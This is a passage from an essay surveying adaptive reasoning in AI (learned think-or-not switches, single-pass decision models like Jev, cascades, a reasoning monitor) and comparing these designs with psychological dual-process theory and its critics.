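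A model can also learn to choose for itself. In *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights learns by reinforcement learning whether to reason and for how long. A reference model first attempts each training problem several times. Its success rate, multiplied by 0.9, gives a number α, and the average length of its answers is τ. The reward for a new answer of T tokens is

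r = V × (1 + λδ) − α

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and δ sets the size of a bonus for brevity. A direct answer gets the full bonus (λ = 1). If the model reasons first, λ = exp(−αT/τ), so the bonus shrinks as the answer gets longer, and it shrinks faster on easy problems.

When the model reasons for the usual length (T = τ), a correct answer keeps 41 percent of the bonus if the reference model always solves the problem (α = 0.9), and 91 percent if the reference model solves it one time in ten (α = 0.09). Wrong answers get no bonus, however short they are.

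When2Think reasoned on about 20 percent of the easiest problems in one set of mathematics questions and on over 70 percent of the hardest. On the 2024 AIME, it used 28 percent fewer tokens than before training, and the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46 to 56 percent. It chose to reason on every AIME problem, so the switch did not produce this saving. Better training data may explain much of the improvement. DeepScaleR, a model trained on the same problems without the switch or the brevity bonus, solved 58 percent and used fewer tokens than When2Think. The switch was more useful on varied grade-school problems, where When2Think used 1,052 tokens per answer, compared with 1,652 for a version trained only to reason, and was about one point less accurate.

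A learned switch may also fail on unfamiliar questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested AutoThink, an earlier switch, on S1-Bench, the smaller of two models skipped reasoning 91 percent of the time. Its answers became much shorter, but its accuracy fell from 81.5 to 60.1 percent.

### Dividing a task into fast and slow parts

A long task usually contains both easy and hard steps. *System-1.x* (2024) describes a planner whose controller splits a problem into parts and assigns the easier ones to a fast method and the harder ones to a slow one. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *DualSpec* that this planner is limited to specific planning settings and needs extensive training.

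Zhong and colleagues studied research agents, which answer a question by searching the web, alternating between writing search queries and choosing pages to open. They found that reasoning helped more with writing queries. When they had a model called MiroThinker write its queries without reasoning, its score on 103 research questions fell from 63.1 to 57.3 percent. When it chose pages without reasoning, it scored 64.1 percent. Another model, Qwen3, showed the same pattern. For each model, the drop amounts to only six questions, but it makes sense that writing a query needs more thought, because the agent has to invent the query but can pick a page from a list.

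### Decision models

In autumn 2026, several companies began selling models that never reason in writing. These decision models take some text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer after a single pass. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on September 15, was the first to attract wide attention. It can choose among up to 255 options, place something on a scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains that TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80 percent should be right about 80 percent of the time.

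TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes language models as "quintessential System 2 machines". This reverses the usage of Nye and colleagues, who compared language models to System 1 in 2021. They were contrasting producing a sentence with checking it, whereas the makers of decision models contrast a single pass with the many passes needed to write a text. By the newer usage, GPT-3 was a System 2 machine even when it answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, because it wrote that answer token by token.

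The technical difference between a decision model and a language model can be small. OpenAI's Decisions API, a competitor to Jev, runs on the language model GPT-6 Luna. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a decision model. They labelled the possible answers A, B, C and so on, and read the probabilities of those letters from a single pass.

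In tests by Deußer and colleagues, Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of 37 sets of questions, and all 346,009 requests cost less than $10 in total. Jev did best when the gist of a short text was enough. It judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 96.5 percent accuracy, but solved only 35 percent of a set of short mystery stories. More surprisingly, on a general exam it did better on questions that required a lot of calculation than on the others. Deußer and colleagues couldn't rule out that Jev had memorised the exam questions and answers.

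Jev had more trouble when it had to choose one action after another. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole. The tempting first move in the three-block planning problem is the same mistake of heading straight for the goal.

### Which decisions can a fast model handle?

System1-Arena, published in October 2026, is a much larger comparison. It contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources and 138 environments, such as online shops, games and driving simulators, in which a model makes a series of decisions. The table shows results for the 78,362 questions that don't involve choosing actions.

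| Model | How it answers | Correct | Brier score | Typical time | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | One pass | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.3 s | $0.05 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | One pass | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.1 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Writes out probabilities without reasoning | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.3 s | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons briefly first | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | $10.38 |

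The Brier score measures the quality of a model's probabilities, and lower is better. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). With two options, a model that gives the wrong one 90 percent gets 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, while a model that gives it 60 percent gets 0.72. Jev scored better than Luna, so Jev's probabilities were a more reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

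Opus gave about 85 more correct answers than Jev per 1,000 questions and cost about $10.33 more, so each additional correct answer cost roughly 12 cents, which is cheap for a medical question but expensive for sorting junk mail. Opus led by 16 to 18 points on computer code, structured data and forecasting, but by less than 2 on retrieving documents, and Jev was slightly ahead on safety and moderation. Not all of Opus's lead comes from reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B with and without reasoning, and it scored 5.4 points higher with reasoning.

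In the environments, where each decision affects the next, an open language model called Gemma-4-31B had the highest success rate, 32.9 percent, and it chose each action in a single pass, without reasoning. The only model in the comparison that reasoned, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded 24.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was not included. A large decision model, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, reached 26.5 percent, while Jev reached 17.4 percent and the four smallest decision models at most 3.1 percent. The results are better evidence about the effects of model size and training than about whether long tasks need slow reasoning.

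Accuracy on single decisions was also a poor predictor of success on long tasks. Jev, Vega and the language model Qwen3.5-9B all chose correctly in 67.8 percent of isolated steps, yet Qwen completed only 5.7 percent of the long tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate because a wrong action changes every situation that follows.

### Nudging decision models

In November 2026, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues tested in *Nudging Decision Models* whether a website's layout can steer these models. They adapted the simulated grocery shop that Halimeh and colleagues had used with text-generating agents, and had Jev, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1 each shop there 600 times.

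| Model | Kept the preselected product | Chose the product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

Without a nudge, the models chose the same products 47 to 49 percent of the time. All three followed the preselection more than the label, while text-generating agents had followed the label more. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as the pattern dual-process theory predicts for automatic thinking.

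The missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however, because the text-generating agents favoured the label even with reasoning switched off. The software may also have contributed. A decision model picks one thing to click at each step, and keeping a preselected product takes no click, so a model that goes straight to the next page will keep that product without comparing the two. Kaltenpoth and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions and the browser software differed somewhat between the two studies.

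### From a fast model to a slow one

A cascade uses a fast model for every request and passes on to a slow model only the requests that the fast one seems unable to handle. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) contrasts this with choosing a model before either has tried. If the fast model costs c₁ per request and the slow one c₂, then

expected cost = c₁ + P(escalate) × c₂

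*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) adds a third term for the cost of deciding whether to escalate. With Jev, this cost is close to zero, because the probabilities come with the answer. Using the prices above for Jev and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,000 requests would cost:

| Share escalated | Cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.05 + 0.1 × $10.38 = $1.09 |
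| 20% | $0.05 + 0.2 × $10.38 = $2.13 |
| 50% | $0.05 + 0.5 × $10.38 = $5.24 |
| 100% | $0.05 + $10.38 = $10.43 |

The real cost may be somewhat higher, since the escalated requests are probably harder than average and Opus may write longer answers to them. A cascade is cheaper than using the slow model for everything when P(escalate) is below 1 − c₁/c₂. For Jev and Opus, that limit is 99.5 percent. If the first model were GPT-6 Sol, at $2.83 per 1,000 requests, the limit would be 73 percent. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that cascades save little when the small model often fails, because every failure requires a full answer from the large one.

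Cascades of language models are older than decision models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, trained a small network to judge whether an answer was good enough to accept. They reported that their cascade could match the best single model at up to 98 percent lower cost.

A cascade fails when its fast model is confident in a wrong answer. If the fast model gives "10 cents" a probability of 95 percent, the slow model never receives the bat-and-ball problem. People who feel sure of their first answer have a similar weakness. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade that uses Jev to judge the output of other models and escalates its uncertain verdicts to a stronger language model. In one test, a correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 84 percent of the time. But when judging prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge tested performed close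 to chance and was still confident, so escalation would not help much even if it happened.

A company may also decide in advance how many cases to send to a second model. The recruitment service Jack & Jill has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each job and sends the best 2,000 to a second model. TypeSafe reported that Jev's shortlists kept 94.6 percent of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, about the same as the language model it replaced, while the token cost of this step fell by 88 percent. The second model can't recover the other 5.4 percent because they aren't sent to it.

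A fast model can also watch a slow one while it works. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens, and Jev estimates the probability p that the model already has its answer and is only rechecking it. After each pause, the system updates a running total:

S = the larger of 0 and S + ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability above 0.5 raises the total and one below 0.5 lowers it. When the total first rises above zero, the system inserts a reminder that the checks may be useless and resets the total. If the total then reaches a threshold, the system stops the reasoning and asks for an answer. Qian and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5 for one model. Two probabilities of 0.7 in a row are enough to reach it, since each adds 0.85.

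This shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 36 percent, and its average accuracy hardly changed (91.0 percent before, 91.3 after). More than half of the questions were grade-school problems, though, and on a harder set of 500 mathematics problems accuracy fell from 96.2 to 94.8 percent. Qian and colleagues also used the method on questions made unanswerable by missing or contradictory information. Jev then checked for signs that the model had detected the flaw but was still working toward a definite answer. The share of these questions that the model declined to answer rose from 70.5 to 87.2 percent.

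## Does the two-system description fit human minds or language models?

Nye and colleagues likened language models to System 1, while the makers of decision models put them under System 2. Both comparisons assume that human thinking divides into two systems. Engineers usually borrow a simple version of this idea, in which System 1 works by association, like a neural network, and System 2 works by logic, like a symbolic program. Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but other psychologists have objected to nearly every part of the simple version.

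### Do the features occur together?

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, doubted that the attributes listed in the old tables go together so neatly. If they did, the tables would be very useful, because anyone who knew that a process was fast could infer that it was also unconscious, effortless and associative. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made the same objection by counting combinations. Six either-or attributes can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if the attributes always went together.

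Evans and Stanovich concede that some supporters of dual-process theory also expected such a package, but reply that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer name no theorist who predicted a perfect match. They also doubt that any theory in psychology could pass such a test. In their view, a dual-process theory needs only one attribute that reliably separates the two kinds of thinking. They chose dependence on working memory and decoupling, which is the ability to keep suppositions apart from beliefs.

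Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, restate a broader objection. They argue that nobody has shown that whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable are correlated features, and that psychologists should abandon the two types. One of their examples, quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. They call it uncontrollable because no experiment has made people think of 8 or 13 cents first, but intentional because it occurs only to someone trying to solve the problem. This well-known example of a System 1 answer therefore has one feature attributed to System 1 and one attributed to System 2.

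In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied that this attack targeted a view they had already given up, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a distinction predicts nothing if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted papers in which the same defenders still described the two types by the old lists of features.

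The defenders' position is better than this reply suggests. If deliberation needs working memory, it should suffer when another task occupies working memory. That prediction doesn't depend on any other feature, and experimenters tested it by giving people something to memorise while they judged arguments. But the critics seem right that one can't infer the rest of the table from a single feature. Evans and Stanovich themselves list "associative" and "rule-based" among the features that merely tend to accompany each type, and they add that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense. So even if a language model met their definition of System 1, it wouldn't follow that it worked by association, or that the missing part had to be a set of rules.

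### People who are right at once

In the default-interventionist account, a tempting wrong answer comes first and deliberation may correct it. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this order in *Fast logic?* by having people answer every problem twice, first immediately and then after as much thought as they wanted.

In one kind of problem, a group consists of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person picked from it at random is strong. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer, and the researchers counted "engineer" as correct. The other kind of problem was a short argument whose believability conflicted with its logic. Both kinds had control problems without such a conflict.

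The researchers ran four experiments with 419 people in total. In the first experiment, they only told people to give the answer that came to mind first. In the second, they set a three-second deadline, about as long as other people needed just to read the problem and click. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while answering, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. None of these restrictions reduced the share of people who were right both times. The table shows the averages for the problems with a conflict.

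| First answer → final answer | Engineers and boxers | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong → right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right → right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right → wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People usually gave the tempting answer and kept it, which fits the traditional account. Surprisingly, deliberation rarely corrected a wrong first answer. When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 74.8 percent of the time for the engineers and boxers, and 87.6 percent of the time for the arguments.

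Each question had only two possible answers, so some of these people may have guessed. Bago and De Neys reject this explanation because people did much better on the control problems. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much guessing mattered. On the controls, about 8 percent of first answers were wrong for the group problems and 23 percent for the arguments. If all of those were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones. If people guessed as often on the conflict problems, luck would explain up to 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers for the group problems, and up to 23 of the 46 points for the arguments. The evidence for fast correct answers is therefore fairly strong for the group problems and weaker for the arguments.

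De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports the same pattern for other classic problems, including the bat and the ball. People whose final answer is 5 cents often gave that answer straight away. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, restricting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. De Neys concedes that people may still deliberate briefly under any restriction, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation.

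On this view, people learn fast correct answers through practice. Adults have spent years on fractions at school, so an answer that once took effort may now come to mind without it. The ChatGPT models that avoided the tempting answers without writing any steps could have learned to do so in a similar way. This undermines the inference that a logical answer must come from a symbolic module. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, themselves ask what the symbolic part is for if a network can solve structured problems correctly. One good answer is that it can guarantee correct answers, but that is an engineering reason and doesn't depend on psychology.

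### How does anyone know when to think harder?

De Neys also finds a paradox in the default-interventionist account. System 2 is supposed to intervene when the intuitive answer conflicts with the considered one. But a person can't notice that conflict without already having the considered answer, which System 2 is supposed to produce. Sloman's account avoids the paradox because both kinds of process run from the start. However, this takes constant effort, and a person must either hold back the fast answer until the slow one is ready or act on it unchecked.

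De Neys proposes that the conflict arises between two intuitions. If I₁ and I₂ are their strengths, each between 0 and 1, a person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The person starts to deliberate when U rises above a threshold. Deliberation strengthens or weakens the intuitions and stops when U falls back below the threshold.

Here is an example with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.6:

| Experience with such puzzles | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
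|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Answers 10 cents at once |
| Some | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Stops to think |
| A lot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Answers 5 cents at once |

The model explains why both beginners and experts answer quickly. But the strengths and the threshold are hard to measure in people, and researchers could adjust them to fit almost any result. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on the proposal, questions whether it is simple enough and whether anyone could prove it false.

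The strengths of the possible answers are easier to observe in a language model, because the model assigns them probabilities. A cascade that passes a question to a slower model when the first model's answer is uncertain follows much the same rule.

Nye and colleagues' system doesn't need such a rule. People deliberate selectively because deliberation is slow and tiring, whereas a small program can check every sentence with very little computation.

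### Does intuition already have a logic?

Unlike the earlier objections, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's *The Best Game in Town* disputes that intuition works by association. It defends the language-of-thought hypothesis, that much of thinking uses internal symbols that combine somewhat like words in a sentence. For instance, the symbol for John is the same in the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John. On this view, such symbols can also combine with logical operators such as "not" and "if", and the mind can draw inferences from them without conscious effort.

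Some of their evidence comes from how people judge statements like "penguins fly", which is false but follows from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds". When people have to judge only whether the statement is believable, they take longer to reject it after premises that imply it than after premises that don't. The logic of the argument interferes with their judgment even though they weren't asked about it, and even when they have to hold something else in memory.

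They also cite experiments by Kurdi and Dunham on implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from how quickly people sort words and names into categories. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that Ibbonif was malicious. Some then saw one of the shapes, and their attitudes toward Ibbonif followed the shape they saw. Association alone should have left them neutral, because the name had appeared with one good word and one bad word. People who saw no shape formed no attitude.

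Some participants also believed, wrongly, that "if A then B" together with B implies A. The same mistake appeared in their implicit attitudes but not in those of the other participants. This difference is hard to explain by association. But participants read the sentences consciously and could have deliberately drawn the conclusion when the shape appeared, so the sorting task might have measured a stored conclusion rather than an automatic inference. The penguin experiments are better evidence on this point.

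If Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right, the simple equation also fails for System 1, because human intuition already uses something like symbols. A neural network might still have such an intuition, since they allow that networks might implement symbolic structure, and they list the properties a network would need. But their view changes the diagnosis of GPT-3's stories. If a model has Mary drop an apple that Daniel is holding, Nye and colleagues would say it lacks a System 2, while on this view it would have a poor System 1.

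### Comparing the features one by one

The table compares the usual features of the two systems with a language model's direct answer, a chain of thought, and Nye and colleagues' minimal world model.

| Feature | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Minimal world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, like System 1 | Slow, like System 2 | Fast, unlike System 2 |
| Effort | The same for easy and hard questions of equal length | Often grows with difficulty, but can be large for easy questions | Very small |
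| Working memory | Reads the whole prompt, with no small store to fill up | Written steps hold intermediate results, often thousands of tokens of them | Stores a few facts exactly |
| Awareness | Not established | Readable, but may leave out what influenced the answer | Rules that a person can inspect, but no reason to think the program is aware |
| Override | Can't withdraw a token | Can write that an earlier step was wrong | Rejects any sentence that breaks a rule |

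The direct answer matches System 1 fairly well, since it is fast and can be overridden. The chain of thought is the closest match for System 2, since it is slow and lets a model revise a first attempt. The world model, which Nye and colleagues offered as System 2, matches it mainly in its results, since it catches errors but does so quickly and with little computation.

Working memory matters most here because Evans and Stanovich include it in their definition. A person's working memory holds only a handful of items, so remembering four dots can interfere with reasoning. A language model can write tens of thousands of tokens and read them back. Limiting what a model writes restricts it, but the effect isn't always the same as in people. A person under pressure falls back on intuition, whereas DiffusionGemma did worse when Chen and colleagues allowed it only 128 tokens of reasoning than when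 it didn't reason at all.

The world model also fits one part of the definition of System 1 surprisingly well, because it runs autonomously on every sentence, without anyone deciding to start it. Reasoning models that write hundreds of tokens about a trivial question also seem to deliberate by habit.

The definition of System 2 also includes decoupling. Belief bias tests measure something close to this, because a model has to accept premises it would otherwise treat as false. By that standard, some recent models decouple very well. The world model keeps a proposed sentence separate from the story until it has checked the sentence, which is a simple form of decoupling. But it can't work out what would follow if one of its own rules were false.

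The world model in Nye and colleagues' system can only reject answers. People who override an intuition also construct a better answer, and a language model can do the same in a chain of thought.

### The case for keeping the comparison

Kahneman was willing to apply the labels to AI. His remark at the 2020 conference that System 1 knows language supports Nye and colleagues' choice of a language model as System 1, and his remark about symbols supports their choice of a program as System 2. The fast correct answers in Bago and De Neys's experiments weaken the comparison between a program and System 2 more than the one between a language model and System 1.

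*Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) gives the most detailed defence. Sun distinguishes implicit from explicit processes, but not by speed. Explicit processes are symbolic and precise, while implicit ones are approximate and use the distributed patterns of a neural network. Sun argues that language models correspond to human intuition because both are associative, rely on statistical patterns and similarity, learn from repeated experience, and work without step-by-step control.

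Evans and Stanovich treat most of the features on Sun's list as accompanying Type 1 thinking rather than defining it. The last item also doesn't describe models that write out and revise their steps. If explicit thinking is symbolic by definition, the claim that language models lack it depends on what the models can do, which psychology can't settle. The studies Sun cites as evidence of the models' limits date from 2024 or earlier, before a language model matched the best classical planners. Sun did acknowledge that larger models might one day handle all symbolic reasoning, recalling the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's failed prediction that computers would never beat the best chess players.

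Sun would keep a separate symbolic part even then, because people can inspect and control it. This argument doesn't depend on any flaw in language models, so their progress doesn't weaken it.

Sun recommends Clarion, a computer model of the whole mind. It has four subsystems, for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation, and for monitoring the other three. Each has a lower level made of neural networks and an upper level made of symbols and rules. A concept on the upper level connects to many small features on the lower one, and the two levels produce a combined result. Sun suggests using language models to improve the lower level. In Nye and colleagues' system, by contrast, the symbolic part can only accept or reject what the network proposes.

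Gronchi and Perini use psychology more loosely, as a list of ways to connect two components. They match theories in which one process follows the other to AI systems that run a neural network and a symbolic program in sequence, and parallel theories to systems that run both and combine the results. They found no AI counterpart for a theory in which a shallow monitor is always active and starts deeper reasoning only when it detects a conflict. The controller in SOFAI, which decides whether to activate a slow solver, comes fairly close.

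A design borrowed from the two-system theory can work well even if the theory is wrong about people. Gronchi and Perini also warn against copying too closely, because psychologists build their models to reproduce human errors, while engineers want systems that avoid those errors.
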